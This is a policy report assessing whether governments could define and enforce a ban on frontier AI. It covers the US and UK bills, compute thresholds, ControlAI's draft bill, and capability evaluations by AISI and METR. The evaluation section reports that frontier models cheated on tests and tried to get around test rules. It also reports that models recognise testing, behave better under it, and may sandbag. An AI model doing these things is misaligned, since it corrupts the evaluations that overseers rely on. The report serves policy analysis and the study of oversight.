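# Could any government define and enforce a ban on frontier AI? The technical capacity of the UK, the US, the EU and China

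## What must a government be able to do to enforce a ban on frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Several companies that build such models say they are aiming for superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A growing number of legislators and campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, and some also want to halt the training of models more advanced than today's.

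No country is known to have such a ban in force in early December 2026, but two national bills have been introduced. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would impose prison terms of up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It was still a bill on 19 November, when Reason published a hostile commentary, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading was set for 13 November. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the text, and Sobel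 introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but does not forbid training a powerful model. China does not forbid this either.

Bloomington, Indiana, has come closer to such a ban than any country. On 4 November its council voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed the ordinance on 19 November (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes, and had its first chance to do so on 2 December. One of Thomson's objections was that she could not see how the city would enforce the rule without monitoring private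 digital activity. A national government has far more means than Bloomington, but it would have to answer the same objection.

### How a frontier model is made

Developing frontier AI starts with chips that can carry out many simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones. The developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, puts tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips into a data centre, links them so that they work as one machine, and supplies them with as much electricity as a fair-sized city uses.

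The next step is the training run. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, and a standard procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The run repeats this over trillions of fragments, usually for weeks or months. Engineers save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash.

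The quantity of calculation, counted in single arithmetic operations or FLOP, depends mainly on two things. For an ordinary model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP, which happens to be the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would start to bite. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Ten thousand of them would need about a month for such a run. A hundred thousand would need three days, and an official who heard about it a week after it began would be too late.

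At this point the model continues text well but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers train it further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developers' software adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. This later training was once a small addition to the main run, but it has grown, and much of a model's skill at programming or planning now comes from it. It also makes a ban harder to draft, because anyone who holds the parameters can do more of it later, in another place, with far fewer chips than the main run needed.

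In the last stage, the developer tests the model, sometimes with a government body or another outside group, and decides whether and how to release it. Most American developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then copy, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can also use the model only in-house, for instance to write the code for its successor.

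### Three things a ban might forbid

A legislature could ban building superintelligence, ban training above a set amount of computation regardless of the resulting model's capabilities, or allow development but ban the release or use of the finished model. The American bill includes elements of all three. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal regulator is running. Stan explains that a company would then need a charter from the regulator to build or sell such systems.

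A ban on release resembles the rules for medicines or cars, which states have long practice in enforcing. Officials can find a seller through its customers and bank account, and they can obtain the product and test it much as a customer would. Bloomington's ordinance was a ban of this kind, but the mayor doubted that the city could enforce it. Her doubt makes most sense for private users, because somebody who runs a downloaded model at home sells nothing and leaves little trace. A release ban therefore looks workable against companies that sell access, but much less so against individuals once a model's parameters are public.

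Enforcing a ban on training runs demands more of the state. A run takes place inside a private building and has no customers, so outsiders can see little beyond chip purchases and a large electricity bill. Officials must learn of the run while it is still going on, whether from the developer, from the companies that supply the chips and power, or by inspecting the site. They would then have to act against a company that has not yet harmed anyone.

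A ban on building superintelligence requires all of this, and it also requires officials to forecast what a model will be able to do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its design or size. Testers discover them by trying the model, and some appear only after further training. If a government waits until a model has the forbidden ability, it is too late to prevent it. If it acts earlier, it has to stop training runs that might produce that ability and defend that judgement in court. Sanders and Casar try to deal with later training by covering any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the banned level. That is sensible given how models are made, but officials must then also predict how easily a system could be modified. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A September order by President Trump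 also gave AI in general the name "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*), and federal bodies now use the term that way (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). An American statute against superintelligence therefore could not rely on the government's ordinary usage to define the term.

Campaigners still want the harder bans because a superintelligence could be dangerous before its release. A developer could comply fully with a release ban and still have a superintelligence on its servers, where its staff could use it and foreign spies could try to steal it. The first purpose of ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is "the effective prevention of the development" of such systems within the United Kingdom, and the bill would create monitoring and control powers to achieve this.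 People who think the danger begins with release have much less reason to want the state to monitor data centres.

### Five tasks of enforcement

Whichever of these a government forbids, its officials have five things to do.

1. Define the banned thing, precisely enough that a developer can tell in advance whether a project is legal and a court can tell afterwards whether it was.
2. Find it. For a training ban this means knowing who has large numbers of chips and what they are doing with them.
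3. Examine it. Officials need access to the model or to the records of the run, and people who understand what they are looking at.
4. Order it to stop. The order has to bind the developer, carry a penalty that a very rich company would notice, and arrive before the run is over.
5. Confirm that it has stopped. A halted run leaves checkpoints behind, and a developer can copy the latest one to another data centre, perhaps in another country, and carry on from there.

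The rest of this report is organized around these tasks. A state must be able to do all of them, and it may do one well and another badly. Even an excellent testing laboratory is of little help against a training run that nobody has reported, and officials can't use a power to halt training if they can't show that the law covers the run in question.

A government also may not have time to build the capacity to enforce a ban after passing it. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin immediately and end only when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place. Until then, existing agencies would presumably have to enforce it.

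### Evaluators and regulators

Those agencies are either evaluators, which test models and advise, or regulators, which can compel developers to comply. Depending on the powers the legislature has given it, a regulator can demand documents, impose fines or forbid a product. A developer may lose some goodwill in government if it turns an evaluator away, but it breaks the law if it refuses a regulator. An evaluator can do much of the third task and help with the first, but it cannot do the fourth.

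Technical expertise and legal authority often belong to different government bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the prospects for AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It says that in both governments the people who know most about testing frontier models often lack the authority to act, and the agencies with authority lack the specialists. The gap hinders diplomacy, but it would be a bigger problem for a ban, because two governments can at least begin talks through weak institutions, while a body without legal authority cannot compel a developer to stop.

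Britain's institution is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it evaluates leading models before their release.

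The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It too dates from November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since this autumn's change of vocabulary, it has had the name that appears as the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (The name used below is CAISI, which appears on most of its published work.) It evaluates models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Asia Society calls it the largest reservoir of such testing expertise in the US government, and notes that it is not a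 regulatory body.

The European AI Office is the regulator among these bodies. The European Commission set it up as part of the Commission in 2024, and it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. It is also responsible for evaluating models, so on paper the EU has put expertise and authority in one body.

China has no single equivalent. The main regulator of generative AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which took on its present role in 2014 and answers to a Communist Party commission under Xi Jinping. It began by regulating online content and moved into AI through its rules for algorithms. The industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and the security services also have a role in AI policy. Asia Society finds that China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the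 risks of frontier models.

### Where the developers are

Most frontier developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The largest AI data centres are also in the United States, among them xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. China comes second, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent supplies its chips. The best-known developer in the EU is Mistral, in Paris, whose models trail the leaders.

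A government's strongest powers stop at its borders. Inside them, police can enter a building, a court can jail an executive, and an official can have the electricity cut off. Its main option against a developer abroad is to threaten to bar the company from its market. That is a serious threat when the market is as large as the EU's, but a company can withdraw its product and keep training. If Britain passed Sobel's bill, nearly all the world's frontier training runs could continue, which may be why the parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement.

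A country that did try to reach American developers could expect resistance from Washington. NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its centre's duties. The United States, in turn, has limited reach over Chinese developers. NIST has published evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it could obtain without Chinese permission because both are open-weight. Its testers could examine the models as closely as they liked, but only after training had finished and the parameters were public.

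## How could a law say which AI is banned?

Legislators can define a banned AI by the amount of computation used to train it, by what tests show it can do, or by the harm it could cause or its makers intend. Training compute is by far the easiest of these to write into law, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

### Limits on training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × text fragments (or tokens), gets its 6 from the way training works. To make a prediction, the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

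6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission (2025) accepts this method in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It also accepts a calculation from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, and the Commission assumes in its worked examples that chips reach half of their peak. At that rate, the same run would take 20,000 H100s about six weeks. Officials with records of chip use can therefore check a figure that the developer derived from the model's design.

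A model trained on between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not those used in the United States, though none of the laws or proposals that set these thresholds forbids a training run. EU officials presume that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the AI Act as it stood in late July. Its developer then has extra duties. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and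 Lori Trahan, also uses 10^26.

People who want a halt set the threshold much lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It has drafted an agreement for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would prohibit all training above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. They would require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22.

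| Rule | Compute (FLOP) | Effect above that level |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban on all training |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause until a new federal regulator is running |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
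| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | 10^26 | Transparency duties and outside audits |

The 400-billion-parameter model used 36 times the training compute that MIRI's limit allows. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used about four and five times the limit, respectively. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones like them.

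MIRI sets the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict from small training runs how well a large model will guess the next token, but nobody can reliably infer from that whether the model will, say, be able to do AI research by itself. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI chose a limit well below that frontier to be cautious, and calls even this a gamble.

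This cautious threshold would extend the ban well beyond the handful of companies that people usually associate with frontier AI, because a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. The agreement would also require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

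### What to count

Someone also has to decide which calculations count toward the total. The European Commission wants developers of the largest models to include nearly all the compute that makes the model more capable. If a developer has one model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten to train another, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are public. Compute for safety tests and for experiments that only taught the engineers something does not count.

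The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. An error of that size hardly matters when the consequence is more paperwork, but it would matter a good deal under the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes prison terms. Prosecutors would probably have to avoid charging anyone who was only slightly over the limit.

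### Ways around a compute limit

The most serious problem is that better algorithms make any fixed compute limit looser every year. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and its researchers think the recent pace is much faster. Even at threefold, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 10^25 in a little more than two years, and would fall below MIRI's limit of 10^24 about two years after that. A reader who commented on MIRI's post thought it possible that superintelligence needs only 10^20 operations, or about 27 hours on a single H100, a scale of computing that no state could police.

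MIRI proposes restricting research as well as training. Its agreement would control or prohibit work on training methods that need much less compute, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Developers whose training runs were monitored could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If this worked, the compute limit would stay meaningful for longer, but governments would also have to police ideas, which are much harder to find than chips. The precedent MIRI cites for these controls is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it.

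Training after the main run is easier to cover, at least in the wording of a law. California and New York add all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a model's total training compute, so a model can cross the threshold long after its developer first finished it. None of the thresholds in the table includes the compute a model uses to answer questions, although MIRI acknowledges that this may also affect performance.

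Defining a banned model gets harder when someone other than the original developer does the later training. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company in the EU that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the model were open-weight, a company could download it, add 1.1 × 10^25 operations and stay below that mark, although the same compute would put a new model over the EU's threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives draft counts only later training by "the developer of such model", and does not make clear what happens when someone else does it. MIRI's limit of 10^23 operations for later training closes this gap for anyone who obeys it. For this model, that limit is 120 times stricter than the EU's one-third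 rule.

A developer can also copy from a stronger model through distillation, in which a small model trains on the answers of a large one and picks up much of its ability with far less compute. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into the large model. New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but legislators dropped that part in March when they brought the law closer to California's, according to Cooley. Distillation probably matters less to a ban on superintelligence than to these laws, because it mostly spreads abilities that already exist. But it would matter a great deal once one country had trained a model that the others had banned.

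### Limits on ability and limits on harm

MIRI would prefer to ban dangerous abilities directly, but it falls back on compute because testers can discover those abilities only after training. The EU uses both a compute threshold and a capability test, under which a model poses systemic risk if tests and benchmarks reveal high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision or after a warning from its scientific panel. A capability test suits a law that imposes duties on finished models, but a law meant to stop anyone from making such a model would have to forbid some earlier step. The US order of June 2026 relies on a classified test for a "covered frontier model", but a ban would need a public definition, because a government can hardly imprison people for breaking a rule they were not allowed to read.

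American lawmakers have also tried to define the harm. In the California and New York laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The New York State Senate's text excludes risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

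This definition is less exact than its numbers suggest, because they refer to an accident that has not happened, and judges would have to decide whether it was "foreseeable and material". At present the definition mainly determines what a company must plan for and report. New York's original law went further and forbade large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the legislature also removed that prohibition in March. The U.S. House of Representatives draft treats risk as acceptable when the expected benefits outweigh it. A ban based on that test would be very weak, since every developer expects its model to do a lot of good.

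### ControlAI's draft bill

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines the AI it would ban by a combination of ability, harm and intention. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI to draft it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill sets no compute thresholds, unlike an earlier ControlAI plan. That plan would have required a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations, and another for any data centre able to perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is roughly 100 H100s at peak speed.

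Section 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is sensible because a court would find it easier to decide whether a system could defeat the police than whether it outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

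But the verbs vary a lot in strength. Software that helps a burglar hide from the police circumvents them, though the drafters surely meant something more like defeating an army. Only the words "serious damage" separate the two, and ControlAI does not define them. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. ControlAI also worked with Sobel on an amendment to a cyber security bill, which defines superintelligence differently. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the term there means AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would apparently have to be able to do all three, so a model could count as superintelligence under one text and not under the other.

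No court could apply section 3 to a model that does not exist yet, so most of the bill deals with precursors.

Section 4 covers precursor resources, meaning measurable inputs essential to a process leading towards superintelligence. The home secretary must list compute as one and may add others. Listing a resource lets the government require large suppliers to keep a register of who gets it, but does not ban anything.

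Section 5 covers four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do these things "independently", with no person in meaningful control of the important steps. The definition would therefore cover an agent that finds its own way into a network, but probably not a chatbot that answers a hacker's questions.

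Section 6 covers precursor accelerants, which are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The bill lists automated AI research as one, and section 14 makes it a crime to pursue such a goal intentionally. The research is illegal if the AI shapes its aims, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could let its agents run experiments that a researcher had chosen, but could not let them choose and run the next ones without approval. MIRI quotes OpenAI's plan to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, a goal the company could not legally pursue in Britain under this bill. This is probably the clearest of the bill's tests because it concerns how a developer works rather than what a training run will produce, although lawyers would still argue about what counts as an important stage.

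Sections 7 to 9 contain the main offences. It would be a crime to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. It would also be a crime to intentionally work on developing one or on making its development easier, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of either. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

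A prosecutor could use a company's own statements that it is aiming for superintelligence as evidence of intent. A company that stopped making such statements would be much harder to convict by proving intent, which may be why the drafters added recklessness.

### How much ordinary research would the bill catch?

Read literally, the bill would make some researchers with no interest in superintelligence guilty of its most serious offence. Suppose a university group trains a model to break into networks on its own, so that hospitals can find their weak points before criminals do. Under section 7(2), making superintelligence easier to develop includes any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill, and breaking into systems is one of those skills. Section 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was part of research for another purpose.

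Section 8(2) applies even to people who did not intend to develop such a skill. If somebody's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or is materially connected with one, the court must presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or of making its development easier. An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase, whatever the starting point, so a model that went from hopeless to mediocre at hacking would count. Programming and hacking draw on much the same knowledge, so a company that improved its programming assistant could easily trigger the presumption. The drafters evidently saw this overlap, because section 13(4) requires the home secretary to make rules about abilities that carry over into the four skills.

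Despite the presumption, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court would have to consider what precautions the developer took and whether anyone ignored warnings. The precautions the home secretary prescribes must be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary must explain to Parliament why they restrict no more than necessary. These rules would probably protect most people working on a programming assistant, but they would protect the university group less. That group meant to improve the skill, so the prosecutor would not need to prove recklessness.

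Setting a minimum level of skill would fix much of this. Officials could publish a test and say that improvements below a certain score do not count. Section 13(3) allows regulations to set such thresholds, but a court could treat them only as evidence, so a developer who stayed below the published score could still face prosecution. The draft also needs routine corrections, such as to section 20, which sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7) when the offence is in section 13(9). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the British government is exploring narrower measures on national security risks instead.

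### Combined tests, revisions and exemptions

Supporters of a ban can reply that a law need not rely on one measure. A compute limit could determine which projects must report to the government, and tests of a model's abilities could then determine which must stop. The EU already combines the two to some extent, since its compute threshold creates a presumption that a developer can argue against. A ban on training could not copy this exactly. Before starting a very large run, a developer would have to show that the finished model would be harmless, which nobody can do, so the compute limit would have to be final for the largest runs.

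Officials can also revise the thresholds as the technology changes, but the EU's was still 10^25 in late July, even though the Commission can change it without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for this year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged a change but the Commission had not committed to one.

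France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to spare local companies, MLex reported. That makes sense if the aim is to pick out only the most powerful models of the day, but a ban meant to keep everybody below a dangerous level of ability would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Officials would then have to outlaw projects that were legal a year before, over the objections of the companies running them. MIRI's proposal would let the head of a new international body change the limits at once in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would need the approval of both the United States and China.

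Exemptions for narrow systems would make a low limit easier to tolerate. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not cover a large model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The American laws apply only to models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, and MIRI suggests exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But a narrow system can still be dangerous. A model trained only to write software and run AI experiments would be narrow by most definitions, but ControlAI specifically identifies that kind of work as a step towards superintelligence. MIRI would have officials authorise specialised runs, which seems safer than exempting a whole category, but the officials would need to be able to judge from a training plan what the model is likely to become.

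## Can officials tell whether a model has crossed the line?

Officials have to test a model to learn what it can do. A good test, or capability evaluation, can show quite convincingly that a model has some ability, but it is much worse at showing that a model lacks one. Officials also cannot test the models that a ban on training concerns, because those models do not exist yet.

### How an evaluation works

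Testers begin with a threat, such as a criminal who uses AI to break into company networks, and build tasks that call for the same skills. Britain's AISI describes its two kinds of cyber task in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In the smaller kind, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The larger kind, called a cyber range, is a simulated company network. An attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

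A model by itself only produces text, so the testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. They also set a budget, usually in tokens. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the rest of its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a few practice tasks to find a scaffold that suits it. They then run it six times on each main task, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the records for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. This typically takes at least one to two weeks.

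To put the score on a human scale, METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and times them. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In its simplest form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. AISI prefers the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

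The testers then have to infer the risk from the score. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. A model that completes a range could presumably attack a small, badly protected company, but the result doesn't establish that it could steal from a bank.

### Small budgets hide ability

In its briefing *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the token budget step by step instead of scoring each model once. It recorded how the results changed in cyber, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates the briefing to 3 July.

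On the small cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Software scores rose by about a quarter when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million. Healthcare scores levelled off early, and AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work.

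A model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and billions on one that takes a week, so a fixed token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A government that repeated the same test with the same small budget every year would therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

A ban would therefore have to specify the token budget in its legal definition. Suppose a law forbade models with an 80% cyber horizon above ten hours. By AISI's figures, the same model would be legal if tested with 2.5 million tokens and illegal if tested with 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report results over a wide range of budgets, especially where policy depends on the results, but a law would still have to set one budget for deciding whether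 a model is banned.

### Other sources of error

The tests are also becoming too easy. In May, the longest of AISI's small tasks took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Such a result puts a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Harder tests are expensive to make, because somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but a tiny part of a government's budget.

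Human times are uncertain too, but METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the models' horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Officials can therefore be fairly confident about how fast models are improving but much less confident about a particular model's horizon, which is what a legal limit depends on.

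A model can look more capable than it is by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the hard task it was set. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such behaviour in all of its capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cyber tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read the records of a successful run before they can trust the result.

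AI systems also typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This mainly makes tests of conduct unreliable, such as whether a model would disobey its operator, but METR warns that capable models might also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of this and had OpenAI answer a list of questions (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results. A government enforcing a ban could not rely on a developer's answers in the same way, because an honest answer might send the developer's staff to prison.

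### AI research is the hardest ability to measure

Campaigners worry most about AI that can do AI research, and METR has tried to measure this ability directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times in the new tests are estimates, because few people have done the tasks.

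Those figures come from work that a computer can mark, but METR also set tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer's lawyers would point out that there are only a few such tasks and that the marks are the opinions of METR's employees.

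Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests of checkable work greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those implied by figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI's success with their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from a general index of benchmark scores rather than measuring them. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap itself is real.

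### How far models advance during a legal delay

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over a delay of m months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and a six-month delay between a test and legal action, the factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

The British government cites a slower rate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The five-month figure is AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, rounded up, and AISI used the small token budget to make it. For models from the past year, the doubling time is 67 to 91 days on that budget and 40 to 50 days on 50 million tokens, according to The Decoder's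 *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

| Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, since late 2024 | 5 months | 2.3 times |
| Mostly software, METR | 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| Cyber, past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 4–7 times |
| Cyber, past year, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 13–24 times |

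The last row is the least certain because it comes from a handful of models whose time horizons are close to or beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Tripling task length is also not the same as tripling ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, where today's best models are, each further tripling of task length is about equally hard.

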